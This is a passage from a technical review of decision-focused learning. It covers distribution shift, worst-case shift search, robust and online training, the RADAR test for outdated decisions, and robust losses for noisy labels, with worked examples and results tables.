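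Decision calibration, a related requirement, can handle a complicated feasible region, but only if the region is specified in advance. It groups cases by the decision the forecast leads to. Within each group, the average predicted loss of every feasible decision must equal its average actual loss. For example, if a driver takes road A on 100 days, and the forecast travel times for those days average 10 minutes for A and 12 for B, then the actual times must also average 10 and 12 minutes, though the forecasts for individual days may be wrong.

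The driver then knows that always taking B on those days would not have been better. In general, the chosen decision has the lowest predicted cost, and the average predicted costs within the group equal the average actual costs, so no single alternative would have cost less on average. This guarantee is weak, because a model that predicts each road's long-run average cost every day also satisfies it, even though it ignores the traffic.

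Checking the requirement takes a lot of data when there are many possible decisions. The road grid with 40 roads has 70 routes from one corner to the opposite one, so 1,000 training cases average about 14 per route. A knapsack with 100 items has far more possible loads than any data set has cases.

A new feasible region brings new decisions, and a calibration check on the old decisions may not apply to them. The model in the previous section that misjudged the top and right sides of the block is perfectly decision-calibrated on the training trip, because it predicts the total for each route correctly. But it picks the worse route on the trip along the other diagonal.

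## What happens when the data distribution moves?

Decisions can get much worse when the data change, even if the constraints and the goal stay the same. On records of requests to language models, an ordinary decision-focused model had 13 per cent regret on familiar data and 68 per cent on the hardest test set. Training on artificial cases designed to be difficult more than halved both figures. But the experiment did not include an ordinary model trained for accuracy, so it does not show whether decision-focused or accuracy-focused training works better when the data change.

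### Measuring a shift by its effect on decisions

A small change in the data can do more damage than a large one. In the three-route example, adding 10 to the costs of routes 2 and 3 moves the list of costs by about 14 units, but route 1 is still the cheapest. Adding 3 to the cost of route 1 moves the list by only 3 units, but a firm that stays on that route now pays 7 when it could pay 6.

Liu therefore calls the Wasserstein distance "decision blind". A decision-focused version pairs cases from the two distributions so that using one case's best decision in the other causes the least average regret. If every case in both distributions has the same best decision, its value is zero, however far apart the costs are.

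Even this measure cannot show how well a particular model will perform after a shift. In the clinic example, the test scores shifted but the distribution of treatment benefits did not change. Any distance between the old and new distributions of benefits is therefore zero, yet both models failed completely.

In *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) take a trained model and search for the shift that most harms its decisions. Their example is an emergency room with a scarce treatment. One group of patients has outcomes that are very hard to predict, but almost none of them need the treatment. A second group is easier to predict, but its patients differ widely in how much they need it. The worst shift for accuracy fills the room with the first group, for whom any allocation is about equally good. An influx of the second group harms decisions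 more, because the hospital then has to make finer distinctions between patients.

The quality of decisions also depends on which cases arrive together. Suppose a hospital can treat one of two patients each day. Some patients need the treatment and others do not, but the model always ranks those who do not need it higher. This matters only on days with one patient of each kind. If each patient is equally likely to be of either kind, independently of the other, the hospital makes a mistake on half of all days. If patients in need always arrive together, it never makes a mistake, although the overall mix of patients and the model's accuracy are the same.

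Ren and colleagues therefore allow for shifts at two levels: how often each kind of day occurs, and which patients arrive on such a day. Let qⱼ be the new probability of group j and Qⱼ the new distribution of people within it. The search is then

Maximize Σ qⱼ · E[decision loss for people drawn from Qⱼ]

Subject to D(q, original q) ≤ ρ₁ and D(Qⱼ, original Qⱼ) ≤ ρ₂ for every group j

D measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and the limits ρ₁ and ρ₂ set the size of the shift at each level.

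The search within a group is difficult because the probability of drawing a particular set of 40 people is a product of 40 probabilities. Ren and colleagues rewrite the problem so that it has diminishing returns, which guarantees that a standard gradient method reaches at least about 37 per cent of the best value. In tests with groups of eight people, the method did much better, reaching more than 80 per cent of the value found by a general-purpose solver in 87 per cent of the settings compared. It may still miss the worst shift, so its result can understate the possible damage.

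They applied the method to US census data, treating each state as a separate group. In one task, a decision maker has a fixed number of places in an aid programme and selects people using a model that classifies their income. The shift that most harmed the model's accuracy caused only 14 per cent as much decision loss as the worst shift for decisions. Someone who tested the programme only against the worst shift for accuracy would have greatly underestimated the risk.

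The search for the worst shift for accuracy puts the most weight on people about whom the model is confidently wrong, while the worst shift for decisions depends on how people compare with each other. In another task, money goes to those with the lowest predicted incomes and does more good the poorer the recipient is. The worst shift for decisions then combines poor people with richer people whose predicted incomes are much too low. People with high actual and predicted incomes get little weight, even if the predictions are far off, because they would not receive money.

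Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis for models trained with an SPO loss and again found that the worst shifts differed. But they expressed each loss as a share of the worst loss found for the same type of model, so the results do not show whether decision-focused models lose more under a shift than accuracy-trained ones.

### Training against the worst distribution

Once a harmful shift is known, a model can train on it. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift*, a 2026 tutorial, distinguishes several situations in which historical data are the wrong data to use. One is a regime shift, in which the system moves to a new season, market or region, and the right data come from the new setting. Another is a stress shift, in which the decision maker wants protection against conditions that are worse than usual but still plausible. Nobody has the new data before a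 regime shift happens, so preparing for stress is often the only option.

Distributionally robust DFL does this by solving

min over models  max over P in the ambiguity set  E_P[cost of the resulting decision]

The ambiguity set contains every distribution P within a chosen distance ε, called the budget, of the training data. Suppose one model has an average cost of 4 on the training data and 12 on the worst distribution in the set, while another has costs of 6 and 8. Ordinary training selects the first model, but robust training selects the second because its worst-case cost is lower. The protection comes entirely from the training cases. The optimizer still treats each forecast as certain, unlike methods that plan for a set of possible values around a single prediction.

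The choice of distance determines which distributions the model prepares for. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, compare three options.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence only allows existing cases to be reweighted. The worst distribution multiplies each case's weight by e^(loss/τ), where τ depends on the budget. At τ = 5, the multiplier for a case with a loss of 10 is about 7.4 times the multiplier for a case with no loss. These weights are easy to compute, but if a hospital's records include no day with more than 60 admissions, reweighting them cannot produce a day with 80.

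A Wasserstein ambiguity set can include that day because it allows the values in each case to change. But finding the worst distribution in the set is hard when the loss is not convex, as is usual with neural networks. Practical methods simplify the problem, often by perturbing individual training cases, and Wen and colleagues argue that this can make the model too cautious.

Their own method uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates artificial data by starting with noise and removing it step by step. The denoising loss measures the network's error in removing noise that has been added to real data. The ambiguity set contains the distributions that such a network can generate with a denoising loss of at most ε on the training data.

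This limit also bounds a KL divergence, up to a constant, but in the opposite direction from usual. A limit in the usual direction rules out any case that the training data could not contain, whereas this one requires the generator to keep covering the training data but lets it add new cases. By itself, a reverse KL limit of 0.03 would allow a generator to devote about 3 per cent of its output to any cases, however extreme. The generator therefore probably does as much as the limit to keep the artificial cases realistic, because it starts from a version trained on real data and Wen and colleagues adjust only the last 10 of its 500 denoising steps.

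### How 3D-Learning works

3D-Learning alternates between making the data harder and improving the predictor:

1. It adjusts the diffusion model to increase the cost of the current predictor's decisions, minus α times the denoising loss.
2. It updates the penalty weight α, raising it if the denoising loss exceeds ε and lowering it otherwise. It then repeats these two steps several times.
3. It generates a set of artificial cases from the adjusted diffusion model.
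4. It trains the predictor to make better decisions on those cases, then starts again with the new predictor.

If J is the denoising loss and η the step size, the update to the penalty weight is

α ← max(α + η(J − ε), 0)

Adjusting the diffusion model requires a gradient, even though the cases it generates are random. To get one, Wen and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. They treat each denoising step as an action and the cost of the final decision as the reward. PPO then makes sequences of steps that lead to high-cost cases more likely, but limits how much any one update can raise their probability.

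The method was tested on a problem faced by operators of language-model services. The operator must choose computing capacity for each of 28 periods before knowing how many tokens, or pieces of text, the service will have to process. Too little capacity forces the service to shorten answers or turn requests away, while too much wastes electricity.

The data come from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. All models trained on 751 sequences from conversations in 2023. The test sets also included coding requests and data from 2024. This table gives normalized regret, in order of the Wasserstein distance between each test set and the training data:

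| Test data | Distance | Ordinary DFL | Robust, KL | Robust, Wasserstein | 3D-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations 2023 (familiar) | 0.0001 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Code 2024 + conversations 2024 | 0.069 | 43.6% | 30.7% | 39.8% | 18.1% |
| Conversations 2024 | 0.096 | 10.0% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Code 2024 | 0.101 | 61.0% | 45.6% | 62.7% | 27.8% |
| Code 2023 + conversations 2024 | 0.136 | 17.9% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 7.0% |
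| Code 2023 | 0.146 | 39.9% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 22.1% |
| Code 2023 + code 2024 | 0.157 | 68.3% | 50.7% | 68.9% | 31.4% |

3D-Learning has the lowest regret on every test set. Its regret rises by 26 percentage points from the familiar data to the worst set, compared with 55 for ordinary DFL. Its relative increase is slightly larger, sixfold compared with fivefold, but only because it starts from a much lower level.

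Distance from the training data is a poor predictor of how much a shift hurts performance. The 2024 conversations and the 2024 coding requests are almost equally far from the training data, at 0.096 and 0.101, but ordinary DFL has 10 per cent regret on the conversations and 61 per cent on the coding requests. It even does better on the 2024 conversations than on the familiar data. It does worst on the three sets that contain 2024 coding requests, including a mixed set that is closer to the training data than any other shifted set.

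(The figure for the worst set is also puzzling. Normalized regret on a simple pool of two data sets should lie between the figures for its parts, but the mixture of coding requests has higher regret than either year's requests alone. Wen and colleagues must have built it in some other way, or from an unrepresentative selection.)

KL training did better than Wasserstein training on every shifted set, even though it can only reweight old cases while Wasserstein training can include new ones. The ability to include new cases therefore does not explain the ranking of the robust methods. On the two hardest sets, Wasserstein training was slightly worse than no robust training. Adding copies of the training data with random noise, a much simpler remedy, reduced average regret from 36 per cent to 28 or 29 per cent, depending on the type of noise. Average regret was 33 per cent for Wasserstein training,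 26 per cent for KL training and 16 per cent for 3D-Learning.

Some of this improvement probably has little to do with shift. Robust training usually gives up some performance on familiar data to do better on unfamiliar data, but here every robust method also improved on familiar data. With only 751 training sequences, the ordinary model may have overfitted, and extra artificial cases would reduce overfitting even without a shift.

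When Wen and colleagues added further noise to the worst test set, 3D-Learning's regret averaged 47 per cent of ordinary DFL's. The ratio was 46 per cent without the added noise, so the noise hardly changed 3D-Learning's relative advantage.

### What the missing baseline leaves open

All the methods in the table train for decisions, so the closest comparison with accuracy training is a version of 3D-Learning that uses mean squared error in place of decision cost. The decision-focused version had 6.1 per cent lower regret on average, but it did slightly worse on three of the seven sets: both years' conversations and the mixture of coding requests, which was the hardest set. Wen and colleagues explain that training for the worst distribution in the ambiguity set does not guarantee the best result on every real distribution.

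By comparison, 3D-Learning's average regret is 55 per cent below that of ordinary DFL, so most of the gain seems to come from the artificial cases rather than the decision loss. Cases chosen to make predictions inaccurate were also nearly as useful here as cases chosen to make decisions worse, despite the large differences that Ren and colleagues found between the two kinds of shift. It is unknown how an ordinary model trained for accuracy would have done on the shifted data. In theory, it has a clear advantage under covariate shift only if its model class is well-specified, which is not guaranteed for this workload.

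The method also depends on a well-chosen budget. A budget of 0.03 gave the lowest average regret. Smaller budgets kept the artificial data too close to the original, while larger ones made the model prepare for irrelevant conditions. Wen and colleagues chose the budget using several validation sets, but an operator with records from only one period cannot directly tell which budget will suit the next period.

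Training the predictor took about 4,900 seconds and 6.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 2,100 seconds and less than 35 megabytes for ordinary DFL. Once trained, it takes no more compute to run than the others.

### Updating the model as data arrive

A decision maker can keep updating the model as the data changes instead of preparing for an unknown shift. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) gives the first theoretical guarantees for doing this with a decision loss. In each round, the decision maker observes the features, predicts the costs and makes a decision, then learns the true costs and updates the model. Both the features and their relation to the costs may change between rounds.

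As in ordinary DFL, the gradient is usually zero, so Capitaine and colleagues first smooth the decision by adding a penalty that grows without limit near the edges of the feasible region. This penalty also keeps the smoothed decision inside that region. The smoothed loss has a useful gradient but is generally not convex, and they propose two ways to handle this.

Decision-Focused Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader (DF-FTPL) searches for the parameters that minimize the total loss over all past rounds plus a random term. Because every past round counts equally, the method suits a stable environment better than one that changes abruptly. If conditions change after 1,000 rounds, it takes another 1,000 for the new data to carry as much weight as the old.

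Decision-Focused Online Gradient Descent (DF-OGD) finds parameters that nearly minimize the latest loss, picks a random point on the line between these and the current parameters, and takes a step using the gradient at that point. Picking the point at random makes up for the lack of convexity, because the average slope along the line reflects exactly how much the loss changes from one end to the other, while the slope at one end may be misleading.

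The guarantees use "regret" in a different sense, comparing the model with other models in its class instead of with the best possible decisions. Static regret is the extra cost compared with the best single set of parameters for all rounds. Dynamic regret compares the model with the best parameters for each round separately, which is a harder standard. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on average regret over T rounds are

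DF-FTPL, static regret: m^(3/4) · n^(3/2) · T^(−1/4) + ξ

DF-OGD, dynamic regret: √n · ((1 + P)/T)^(1/4) + ξ

Here m is the number of model parameters, n the number of constraints, and ξ the error in finding the best parameters for a given loss. P is the total distance that the near-best parameters move over all rounds.

These rates are slow. Halving the first term of the static bound takes 16 times as many rounds. The dynamic bound shrinks only if the environment changes more and more slowly on average. If the near-best parameters move by 0.01 in every round, P/T stays at 0.01 and the bound levels off.

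The guarantees also rest on strong assumptions. Near-ties between decisions must be rare, much as in the theory of Hu and colleagues. The algorithm must find nearly the best parameters for a non-convex loss, but gradient descent may stop at a much worse local minimum. The decision maker must also learn the true cost of every option after each round. A delivery firm, for example, learns travel times only on the roads its vans used, unless it has another source of traffic data. The model class does not need to be well-specified, though.

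Capitaine and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simplified knapsack problem in which the decision maker picks the cheapest of five items in each of 5,000 rounds. The model was linear, while the true costs followed a highly curved function of ten features. Both algorithms had lower average costs than online versions of accuracy training and SPO+, despite larger prediction errors. They also did better with 80 items. In a separate experiment, DF-OGD became competitive with accuracy training as the true relation departed further from a straight line.

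This supports decision-focused updating when the model is badly misspecified, but it is weak evidence about lasting change. In the main experiment, the true parameters jumped to a new random point around a fixed centre in every round. They never drifted away from that centre or settled into a new regime, so a model that had learned the centre never had to learn a new one.

### Detecting when an old decision is no longer good enough

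Some decisions take too much work to revise in every round. A police department that redraws its patrol zones has to move staff and reorganize its command structure, so it needs to know whether the change is worthwhile. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) proposes a test for this called RADAR (Regret-based Assessment of Decision Adequacy and Risk).

RADAR raises an alarm when the estimated gap between the average cost of the old decision under current conditions and that of the best decision now possible exceeds a tolerance τ. Responding to every change in the data would raise too many alarms. If calls to the police grow evenly across a city, for example, the data change but the old boundaries may still be best. Monitoring costs alone would also raise a false alarm in this case, because the extra calls raise the cost of every plan. It can also miss a better plan that becomes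 available while costs stay flat.

The test has three steps. First, it infers the decision maker's priorities, such as the relative importance of response times and workloads, by finding weights that make the original decision optimal for the original data. Next, it uses half of the recent data to find the best new decision under those priorities. Finally, it compares the old and new decisions on the other half. Using the same data for both steps would flatter the new decision and cause false alarms. With m held-out cases, and s the standard deviation of the cost differences, the test statistic is

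√m · (estimated gap − τ) / s

At the usual 5 per cent level, the test rejects the old decision if the test statistic exceeds about 1.64. For example, with 400 cases, an estimated gap of 0.15, a tolerance of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the statistic is 2.0, so the decision should be reconsidered.

To monitor continuously, Zheng and colleagues repeat the test on a moving window of recent data and raise the threshold to account for the number of tests. A window can contain data from before and after a change, but if no alternative beats the old decision by more than τ in either period, none can do so on a mixture of the two.

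In one experiment, a shop divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, and images of products stand for customer demand. A harmless shift replaces T-shirts with shirts and sandals with ankle boots but leaves each group's share of demand unchanged. One harmful shift changes the shares in a direction that hardly affects the cost of the old plan, and another makes the three shares more equal. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 trials. The strength of the shift runs from 0 to 1:

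| Shift (strength) | RADAR | Change in average image | Any change in images | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (0.9) | 6% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmful, cost nearly unchanged (0.9) | 68% | 14% | 66% | 4% |
| Harmful, more equal shares (0.3) | 50% | 30% | 100% | 94% |

RADAR is the only test that usually raises no alarm for the harmless shift but usually raises one for the harmful shift that leaves costs nearly unchanged. It is less sensitive when the shares become more equal, and simpler tests raise an alarm sooner in that case. This is partly deliberate, because RADAR requires evidence that the loss exceeds a 10 per cent tolerance, while the other tests look for any change.

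Zheng and colleagues also applied the test to Atlanta's police zones. The city introduced a plan in December 2011 and replaced it in March 2019. With quarterly checks and a tolerance of 20 per cent, RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, almost three years before the replacement. A standard test for changes in the data raised an alarm at every check. The new plan reduced workload imbalance by 43 per cent and response times for urgent calls by 5.8 per cent, so a better plan existed by 2019. But nobody knows when the old plan first became inadequate, so this case cannot show whether RADAR's alarm came at the right time.

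RADAR also depends on having the right model of the decision maker's goals. Several sets of priorities may explain the original decision. If the gap exceeds the tolerance under some sets but not others, collecting more recent data will not establish whether the gap is too large. The absence of an alarm may mean that the decision is still good, that the priorities are unclear, or that there is too little data.

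RADAR evaluates a single fixed decision, whereas a predict-then-optimize system makes a new one for each case. Zheng and colleagues leave extending RADAR to such systems for future work. A natural way to extend it would be to retrain the predictor on half of the recent cases and compare the decisions that the old and new predictors lead to on the rest. An operator could then retrain when decisions would improve enough to justify it, instead of whenever the data change or forecasts become less accurate.

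## What do noisy labels and small samples do, and which losses help?

Noisy labels and small samples worsen decisions under both decision-focused and accuracy training. When the model is too simple for the true relation, decision-focused training usually still produces better decisions than accuracy training, though its advantage tends to shrink. The remedy with the best record is to blend each recorded outcome with outcomes from similar cases before computing regret. This helps most when data are scarce or noisy, and can make decisions slightly worse when data are plentiful and clean.

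Noisy labels and small samples are problems even if nothing changes after training. A travel time recorded on one Tuesday reflects that day's accidents as well as the usual traffic, and a model trained on a few such days may fit the accidents. Shifts in the true outcomes at decision time and deliberate tampering with training data are separate problems.

### Why a single outcome can mislead

Regret, as defined earlier, compares a decision with the best one for a single recorded outcome. Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, call this empirical regret. A decision maker cares more about expected regret, which replaces the recorded costs c with their average μ(z) over cases with the same features z:

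Expected regret = μ(z)·x∗(ĉ) − μ(z)·x∗(μ(z))

A model that predicts the average costs perfectly has no expected regret but still has some empirical regret. With unlimited data this gap is harmless because the same predictors minimize both. In a small sample, a model can lower its empirical regret by fitting the noise. Regret is especially prone to this because a small change in the recorded costs can make a completely different decision look best.

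Some options may also get no training signal. Schutte and colleagues describe a coffee stand that turns each day's chocolate into ice cream, cookies or hot chocolate, depending on the temperature. The recorded days were all either cold or hot, so cookies were never the most profitable choice. Any forecast for cookies therefore has zero regret as long as it doesn't rank them first on any of those days. Cookies would probably be the best choice in mild weather, but the model can easily predict a low profit for them then too.

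Another problem is that options with highly variable costs look best too often. Suppose a driver can take a safe route that always costs 4, or one of three risky routes that each independently cost 2 or 8 with equal probability. The safe route is the right choice because the risky ones cost 5 on average. But it has the lowest cost only when all three risky routes cost 8, which happens on one day in eight. Each risky route has the lowest cost on about 29 per cent of days, if ties are split evenly.

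Schutte and colleagues prove a version of this for options with equal average costs and symmetric, independent variation. As the variation of the safe options shrinks to zero, the probabilities of looking best approach

Each safe option: (1/s) · (1/2)^r

Each risky option: (1/r) · (1 − (1/2)^r)

where s and r are the numbers of safe and risky options. With one of each, both probabilities are one half, so the effect needs at least three options.

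How much harm this does depends on the training loss. Averaged over many days, empirical regret is 1.75 for the safe route and 2.75 for each risky one, so it still ranks the routes in the example correctly. The perturbed Fenchel-Young loss is more vulnerable because its gradient contains the best decision but not the costs. Training settles where the model, under random perturbations, chooses each route as often as that route was best. The model would therefore predict a higher cost for the safe route than for the risky ones, and the driver would always take one of them. SPO+ avoids this mistake in the example because the costs vary symmetrically around their averages.

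### Three robust losses

Schutte and colleagues propose three losses that depend less on the single best decision for a single outcome. The robust-optimization loss compares the model's decision with a cautious one, x_RO(c), instead of with x∗(c):

RO loss = c·x∗(ĉ) − c·x_RO(c)

x_RO(c) = the feasible x with the lowest worst-case cost over the uncertainty set

The uncertainty set contains the cost values that the cautious decision must allow for. Here each recorded cost cᵢ can become cᵢ(1 + ζᵢ), where each deviation ζᵢ is at most ρ in size and the sizes add up to at most Γ. For example, one plan might use a single road that costs 10, and another might use four roads that cost 2.6 each, or 10.4 in total. If one road can become 50 per cent more expensive, the plans cost 15 and 11.7 in the worst case, so the cautious decision is the second plan.

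The top-k loss compares the model's decision with the k best decisions for the recorded costs:

Top-k loss = (1/k) · Σ over the k best decisions xⱼ of [c·x∗(ĉ) − c·xⱼ]

With k = 2, this would give the coffee stand's model a signal about cookies on days when they came second. But a large k discards useful information. If three routes cost 4, 6 and 9, then k = 2 makes the first two equally good targets, though the second costs 50 per cent more. The problem is smaller when there are many good decisions. A grid of 10 by 10 junctions has 48,620 routes between opposite corners, so the ten best usually cost nearly the same.

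The nearest-neighbour loss addresses the noise in the costs themselves. For each training case, it takes the k cases with the most similar features and blends their costs c₍ⱼ₎ with the case's own:

bⱼ = w · c₍ⱼ₎ + (1 − w) · c

Nearest-neighbour loss = (1/k) · Σ [bⱼ·x∗(ĉ) − bⱼ·x∗(bⱼ)]

In the four-route example, with w = 0.5 and neighbours that share the same average costs, a risky route's blended cost is below 4 only if the route was cheap on both days, which has a probability of one quarter. The safe route is then best in (3/4)³, or 42 per cent, of blends and each risky route in 19 per cent, so even the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss would now lead to the right choice.

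If the neighbours' average costs differ from those of the case itself, blending biases the target towards the neighbours. The weight w controls how much. At w = 1, two cases with the same neighbours would have identical targets, and at w = 0 the loss is ordinary empirical regret.

The RO and top-k losses change only the subtracted term, which does not depend on the prediction, so they would not change the gradient of exact regret. They work because SPO+ and the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss use the best decision x∗(c) as a training target, and the robust losses replace that target.

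All three add little computation, since the optimizer finds the new targets once, before training starts. For 100 cases and 200 passes through the data, ordinary training solves 20,100 optimization problems, while the top-k and nearest-neighbour losses need at most 21,000 with k = 10.

These losses still train a model that gives one forecast per cost, which is enough when the objective is linear in the costs. *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where one forecast is not enough. An investor who wants the fastest long-run growth can split money between a bank account that pays 5 per cent and shares whose return is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 170 per cent. The best plan keeps about 46.5 per cent of the money in the bank. But an optimizer that treats a single forecast of the share return as certain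 puts everything into whichever option looks better, even if the forecasting model was trained on less noisy targets.

### Where the robust losses helped

Schutte and colleagues tested the losses with linear models on three problems. Two of these were finding the shortest path across a 10-by-10 grid of junctions and finding the shortest tour through 20 places (the travelling-salesperson problem). In both, the true costs were a sixth-degree polynomial of five features, so the linear models were misspecified. The noise multiplied each cost by a random number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε set to 0, 0.5 or 1.

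In the third problem, a scheduler assigns three tasks to ten machines to minimize electricity costs. The model predicts each day's 48 half-hourly prices from the previous day's, using records from 2011 to 2013. Schutte and colleagues added noise to these prices too.

The table gives normalized regret for the nearest-neighbour loss and for ordinary training on empirical regret. "PFY" stands for the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss:

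| Problem | Training cases | Noise ε | Accuracy (MSE) | SPO+, ordinary | SPO+, neighbours | PFY, ordinary | PFY, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 100 | 0 | 16.0% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Shortest path | 100 | 1 | 67.0% | 61.3% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 56.1% |
| Shortest path | 1,000 | 0 | 13.0% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Shortest path | 1,000 | 1 | 53.2% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 41.9% |
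| Salesperson | 100 | 0 | 22.7% | 9.4% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Salesperson | 100 | 1 | 45.5% | 32.5% | 30.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% |
| Salesperson | 1,000 | 0 | 21.2% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Salesperson | 1,000 | 1 | 41.4% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 26.8% | 22.2% |
| Scheduling | 100 | 0 | 6.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Scheduling | 100 | 1 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 10.4% | 8.6% |

The ordinary perturbed Fenchel-Young loss degrades most when few cases are combined with heavy noise. On the shortest-path problem, it loses its entire lead of almost 8 points over accuracy training, but with neighbours it leads by 11 points. SPO+ keeps most of its lead even without neighbours. These results fit the four-route example, in which only the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss leads to the wrong choice. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of variance, because all costs had the same relative noise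 and the models may simply have overfitted.

With 100 training cases, the robust losses significantly reduced regret in 24 of 36 comparisons on the two routing problems and never significantly increased it. With 1,000 cases, they significantly reduced regret in 13 comparisons and increased it in four. All four increases were on the shortest path problem with little or no noise, and three involved the RO loss. For example, with clean data the RO loss raised SPO+'s regret from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent.

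The best loss varies by problem. With 100 clean cases and the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss, the RO loss did best on the shortest path, at 6.4 per cent, and the top-k loss did best on the salesperson problem, at 5.5 per cent. Schutte and colleagues used the same settings throughout (k = 10, w = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and Γ equal to one eighth of the number of costs), so tuning might improve the results.

The RO loss made almost no difference on the salesperson problem because its budget, Γ, was too large to limit the worst case. There are 190 distances between 20 places, so Γ is 23.75. A tour uses 20 of these distances, and raising all of them by half uses only 10 of the budget. Every tour's worst case is therefore 1.5 times its recorded length, so the cautious tour is the same as the ordinary one. Any single route on the grid also falls within the budget, since it uses 18 roads and the budget covers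 45, yet the loss did change the results there. Perhaps the software allowed the cautious decision to split a trip across several routes. It could then use more than 45 roads, and the loss would work much like the top-k loss.

The evidence from scheduling is weaker because the dataset was small. Only two differences were significant, both in favour of a robust loss. In a single data split with 500 training days and the heaviest noise, the RO loss raised SPO+'s regret from 7.3 to 9.3 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for accuracy training.

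Schutte and colleagues argue that adding a prediction-error term to the loss, a familiar remedy for overfitting, does not improve decisions. Later experiments with blended losses by Jeon and colleagues contradict this. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) also reports that a regularized form of decision-focused training lowered regret in a toy example.

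### How much of the damage is avoidable

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with more training methods. They added the same kind of multiplicative noise to their road-grid and knapsack problems at degree 8. The columns for zero noise repeat their main results:

| Training method | Road grid, no noise | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | Knapsack, no noise | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (MSE) | 15.4% | 15.6% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 2.29% | 3.24% |
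| SPO+ | 4.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 0.76% | 1.77% |
| Perturbed Fenchel-Young | 5.2% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 1.06% | 2.00% |
| Black-box differentiation | 14.8% | 15.8% | 18.0% | 19.1% | 1.08% | 2.07% |
| LAVA | 6.2% | 6.6% | 9.3% | 12.5% | 1.35% | 2.93% |
| PEAR | 4.2% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 10.4% | 0.44% | 1.58% |

On the road grid, raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 5.1 points to the regret of accuracy training and 5.8 points to that of SPO+. SPO+'s regret more than doubles, while that of accuracy training rises by a third. This relative increase makes SPO+ look fragile, but its regret is still only half that of accuracy training.

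Much of the increase is probably unavoidable. Lee and colleagues include the noise in the formula that generates the costs and mention no separate clean test set, so the noise presumably affects both training and test data. Even a perfect forecast of the average costs would then have some regret, which grows with the noise and is the same for every method. This would explain why such different methods all lose between 4 and 6.5 points on the grid when ε rises from 0 to 0.5.

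The gap between two methods is more informative because the unavoidable part cancels out. SPO+'s lead over accuracy training shrinks only from 11.0 points without noise to 10.2 points at the highest noise level. PEAR has the lowest regret in every column, but on the grid at ε = 0.5 its lead over the next two methods is about 0.1 points, far less than the variation between random seeds.

This test measures how well the methods learn from 1,000 noisy records. Lee and colleagues describe it as a test of robustness to misspecification, but the noise multiplies each cost by a factor that averages 1, so the average cost for given features stays the same and the linear model fits it no worse than before. There is also no shift between training and use.

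### Finding the labels that harm decisions

Trustworthy records can help determine how much weight to give the others. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, assume a large training set with some corrupted labels and a small set with clean ones. They train the model for accuracy, but give less weight to cases that push it towards bad decisions.

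Their method combines two older ideas, influence functions and reduced costs. An influence function estimates how the fitted model would change if one training case counted for slightly more, without refitting it. A reduced cost measures how much the predicted cost would rise if the decision moved from its current corner of the feasible region towards a neighbouring one. When every reduced cost is positive, the current decision is optimal under the prediction. A reduced cost close to zero means a small shift in the model could change the decision.

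The method works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the training data with equal weights.
2. For each clean case, check whether the model's decision is the best one under the true costs.
3. If it is, find the neighbouring decision that comes closest to replacing it. Training cases that widen the gap between the two score positively.
4. If it is not, find a neighbouring decision that would truly cost less. Training cases that narrow the gap score positively.
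5. Average each training case's scores over the clean cases, multiply its weight by e^(0.05 × score), and refit the model. Then repeat the process, for five rounds in all.

For a linear model trained on squared error, a training case's influence on a reduced cost is

−(δ·r) · κ

where δ is the direction from the current decision to its neighbour, r is the predicted costs minus the recorded costs in the training case, and κ measures how similar that case's features are to those of the clean case.

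Suppose the model predicts costs of 5 for route A and 6 for route B, but B was cheaper on a clean day. The direction from A to B is δ = (−1, 1). A training case with the same predictions and κ = 1 has recorded costs of 3 and 8, so r = (2, −2) and the influence is 4. Giving this case more weight would wrongly widen A's predicted lead, so its score is −4 and its weight falls by 18 per cent. A case with recorded costs of 6 and 5 has an influence of −2 and a score of 2, so its weight rises by about 11 per cent.

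Zhang and colleagues tested this on random linear programs and on a grid of 4 by 4 junctions. They added random noise to the labels of 30 per cent of the training cases in the linear programs and 20 per cent on the grid, but kept the test data clean. The grid experiments used 30 features, 400 training cases and 100 clean cases. The last column uses a small neural network on a slightly larger grid, with 200 training cases and 30 per cent of labels corrupted. Regret is in cost units here, so only figures in the same column are comparable:

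| Method | Random linear programs | Grid, degree 1 | Grid, degree 4 | Grid, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.356 | 1.003 | 0.348 | 1.432 |
| Reweighting, five rounds | 0.345 | 0.944 | 0.290 | 1.451 |
| Reweighting, one round, simpler weights | 0.353 | 0.983 | 0.321 | 1.396 |
| Reweighting by influence on SPO+ | 0.351 | 0.956 | 0.298 | 1.463 |
| Clean cases only, least squares | 0.418 | 0.999 | 0.378 | 1.421 |
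| Clean cases only, SPO+ | 0.485 | 1.091 | 0.441 | – |
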